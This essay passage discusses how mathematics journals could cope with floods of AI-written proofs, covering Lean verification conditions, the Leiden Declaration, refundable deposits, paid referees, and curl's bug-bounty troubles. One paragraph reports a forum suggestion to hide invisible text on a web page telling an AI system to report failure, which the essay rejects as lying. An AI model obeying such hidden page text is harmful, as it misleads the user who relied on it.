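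### Requiring a formal proof

The Lean community's page *Did you prove it?* shows what a stricter rule could ask for. It sets five conditions for anyone who claims to have proved a theorem in Lean:

1. The code is a complete project, which records the versions of Lean and the libraries it needs, and not a single loose file.
2. The project builds without errors.
3. The build includes the file with the main theorem, since otherwise a successful build says nothing about it.
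4. The proof uses only the three standard axioms.
5. The theorem means what its author says it means.

A computer can check the first four, and the author can run those checks before submitting. The fifth is easy to check for a conjecture already stated in Mathlib, because Mathlib's maintainers have compared the formal version with the original. For any other theorem, a Lean expert has to confirm the statement. The page also warns beginners that stating something in Lean doesn't prove it. For example, Lean will accept a definition that gives a name to the statement 2 + 2 = 5, and an amateur with an overconfident chatbot could easily mistake that for a proof.

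In the forum discussion that Rute started, Patrick Stevens suggested a way around Kevin Buzzard's complaint that the people who most need such guidance don't read it. The page could have a button for copying its text, and mathematicians could answer a dubious claim by asking the author to paste that text into their AI system. Stevens expected the models of December 2025 to recognize that work remained to be done. Many of these authors probably weren't reading the proofs themselves, so the best hope was to change the model's assessment. Snir Broshi pointed out that invisible text on the page could tell the model to report failure. Stevens thought that lying would be wrong and would make people believe that mathematicians had tried to turn their assistant against them.

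Stevens's proposal seems worth adopting, since it requires only one sentence from the mathematician. But the page also had a simpler problem. People who wanted such guidance, including Rute and Boris Alexeev, hadn't heard of it. Alexeev had posted proofs without realizing they relied on Lean's compiler. A journal could avoid this by building the conditions into its submission system, which would reject any upload that failed one of the first four.

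Elliot Glazer proposed something similar, a website where anyone could paste in a proof of one famous conjecture and see either a congratulatory message or the first error. He wanted it for serious mathematicians too, such as a referee who doesn't know what to check when a paper leaves a technical lemma to Lean. The leaderboard that Lean's developers run already works this way. People review each new problem once, and Comparator checks every solution automatically. However, problems with known solutions get preference there. A journal that wanted to do the same for open conjectures could start from *Formal Conjectures*, where anyone can submit a request, with references, to add a problem.

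Timothy Chow argued that an unknown lemma in a preprint is considerably harder to deal with than a famous conjecture. Even if the author is helpful, an average referee will struggle to tell whether the Lean theorem matches the one in the paper. Chow preferred to deal with famous conjectures first. A flooder could exploit this by submitting a thousand obscure theorems, each with a new formal statement. Editors would have less reason to read them, though, because nobody would be waiting for the answers.

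### Norms for authors

In June 2026 a group of mathematicians, historians and philosophers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed and more than 2,600 people have signed. The first threat it lists is that AI can produce plausible but unreliable arguments, which put growing pressure on peer review. These include both prose arguments and formal proofs whose statements don't match the intended ones. *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, from the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, summarizes the danger as "a publication system overburdened with unreliable results".

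The Declaration asks authors to disclose their tools, give precise references and supply formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate". Human authors alone are responsible for a paper's correctness, however much of it AI wrote. The Declaration suggests that organizations setting publishing policy require a human description of the central arguments, formal verification in suitable cases, or an outside review before submission.

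An outside review would move work from the journal's referees to people the author has to find. It would save expert time overall only if it stopped papers that several journals would otherwise have refereed in turn. The Declaration also says that results must appear in peer-reviewed outlets, and that press releases and blog posts can't replace them. This is a sensible response to companies that announce theorems to the press, but it would send more papers to the same referees.

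Making a named person responsible gives an editor someone to question and, if necessary, penalize. This works well on established mathematicians and companies with a reputation to protect, but less well on attackers, who can invent names. An editor could therefore ask an unknown author to explain the key step in a live conversation. That would take an hour instead of days, and few attackers could find 9,500 people to take part, although AI could coach the ones they did find. An honest amateur whose AI system had written a correct proof might also fail this test.

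*The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, explains why readers might want such a test even for correct proofs. Programmers use "technical debt" for the work that a shortcut leaves for later. Cohn describes many AI solutions as "math slop", full of elaborate calculations and unnecessary complications. They may be correct and contain new ideas, but reading them carefully can be exceptionally unpleasant and slow. Human work often starts out the same way, but authors try to clean it up before publishing. If they don't, somebody else has to, and mathematicians give less credit for improving a discovery than for making it.

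Cohn describes a list of open problems as an invitation. Those who accept it benefit from the community's guidance, and in return they help others understand the solution. Someone who posts an unreadable AI proof takes the credit for solving the problem and leaves others to explain it. Cohn expects the norms on credit to change, perhaps quickly. If solvers got little credit until somebody had explained the proof, people who produce proofs carelessly would have less reason to post them, but this wouldn't deter an attacker who only wanted to waste people's time.

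In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao says he would prefer to put much of this material in new outlets, such as large challenges where proof assistants check the solutions, or libraries of rough AI-written proofs that people later refine. He compares training AI models to write publishable papers to refitting cars for streets designed for people. Separate outlets would protect journals from a flood without discarding correct proofs. A library of rough proofs would need a clear warning that nobody had checked them, or AI agents might copy from it as freely as the DeepMind agents copied from theirs.

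### Deposits, paid referees and rewards

A journal could also charge a refundable deposit, say $100, and keep it if a referee finds a fatal error. At First Proof's June price of $12 a proof, an attacker would spend $228,000 to write 19,000 flawed papers. The deposits would add $1.9 million, most of which the attacker would lose.

A deposit is less effective against a single well-hidden flaw, because the journal refunds the money whenever its referee misses the error. It could also discourage honest authors. If a review takes 16 hours at $50 an hour, the deposit has to be about $800 to cover it, and an author who is 80% sure of a proof can expect to lose $160. An AI company could easily afford that, but many students and amateurs couldn't spare the $800 while they waited for the review. No mathematics journal appears to have tried requiring deposits.

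Paying referees without charging authors would be expensive. In the earlier example, 7,600 of the flawed papers get past the AI filter, and reviewing them at $800 each would cost about $6 million, 27 times what the attacker spent writing the papers. Offering money doesn't guarantee enough referees either, since First Proof offered research funding and still needed several rounds of invitations.

Rewards for proofs attract more submissions, as the Wolfskehl Prize did. When a member of the Lean forum proposed paying for formal proofs in 2024, Mario Carneiro warned that Lean wasn't designed for this and that money would encourage people to look for exploits. Niels Voss argued that looking for exploits might not be a bad thing. Voss has a point if the reward is for reporting an exploit, because the developers can then fix the bug before anyone uses it to support a false theorem.

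A journal could pay anyone who finds a fatal error in a paper, perhaps out of the author's deposit. People with good AI referees would then have a reason to use them on other people's work. But an attacker could have an accomplice report the flaw and collect the money, so the journal would have to keep part of each deposit. The journal would also receive many false reports of errors, and someone would have to read them.

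### What happened to bug bounties

Software projects already have this problem. Many offer bug bounties, which are payments for reporting security flaws, and AI has made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. One affected project is curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the share of reports describing a real vulnerability had been above 15% but fell below 5% in 2025. The developers therefore went from reading fewer than seven reports for each real vulnerability to reading more than 20.

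They first asked people to disclose AI use and threatened to ban anyone who sent worthless reports. When that wasn't enough, they stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Node.js, another widely used project, instead began requiring a minimum reputation score on the platform that handled its reports, and gave newcomers a separate way to contact the security team.

By April, Stenberg reported that the worthless AI-written reports to curl had almost disappeared. The project was receiving more reports than before, most of them written with AI's help, but the share that described real vulnerabilities had recovered. Removing the money probably drove away some of the careless reporters. AI models also improved a great deal in those months, so it is hard to say how much the new rule contributed. The developers still had more work than before, because each good report leads to a repair.

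Mathematicians may find it harder than software developers do to remove the incentive to submit. The main reward for proving a famous conjecture is fame, which journals can't withhold. Checking submissions is also harder in mathematics. A security report can include a short program that makes the software fail, and a developer can run it in minutes. The mathematical equivalent is a formal proof, and most of the submissions that worry editors don't have one.

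The curl case also suggests that banning AI-written work would be a mistake. In the autumn of 2025, while the developers were still complaining about worthless reports, a researcher using AI tools sent them a long list of suspected bugs, many of which were real. A ban would have kept that list out, and dishonest reporters would have evaded it by denying that they used AI.

### Who would go unread

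An outsider with a correct but unreadable proof, like the two that Rute remembered, would have no trouble with arXiv's cap today but might not find an endorser. If journals insisted on formal proofs, the outsider would depend on AI to write one, which is becoming realistic for many subjects but not yet for all. Strictly requiring formal proofs would have kept out more than half of OpenAI's October results, most of which are probably correct, even though OpenAI had some of the best models.

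The burden also varies by field. Joseph Myers said in Rute's discussion that *Formal Conjectures* contained over 4,000 lines of supporting material that wasn't yet in Mathlib. Yaël Dillies replied that Google DeepMind was more or less paying for work on that problem. The work had started with difficult definitions that many Erdős problems use, such as random graphs and planar graphs. An AI company therefore has some influence over which subjects become easy to formalize. The Leiden Declaration warns that mathematicians may come to favour questions because they suit automation rather than because experts consider them important. A journal that accepted only formal proofs would add to that pressure.

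Journals could relax the rule by letting authors assume, as an extra axiom with a reference, a published theorem that nobody has formalized yet. Rute was open to this but thought every such axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. A small mistake in copying the theorem could make the axiom false, so a specialist would have to compare the two, but that would still be much less work than refereeing the whole paper.

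A field could also reserve some reviews for papers that don't meet the rules. Suppose it can complete 125 reviews a year and sets aside 12 for 600 such papers, 2% of which are correct. If editors choose 12 papers at random, they will find a correct proof about once every four years. If they first run the AI filter from the earlier example, they will find one about every two years. Most of the correct papers would still go unread, so outsiders would gain more from free help with formalizing their proofs than from a chance at one of these reviews.
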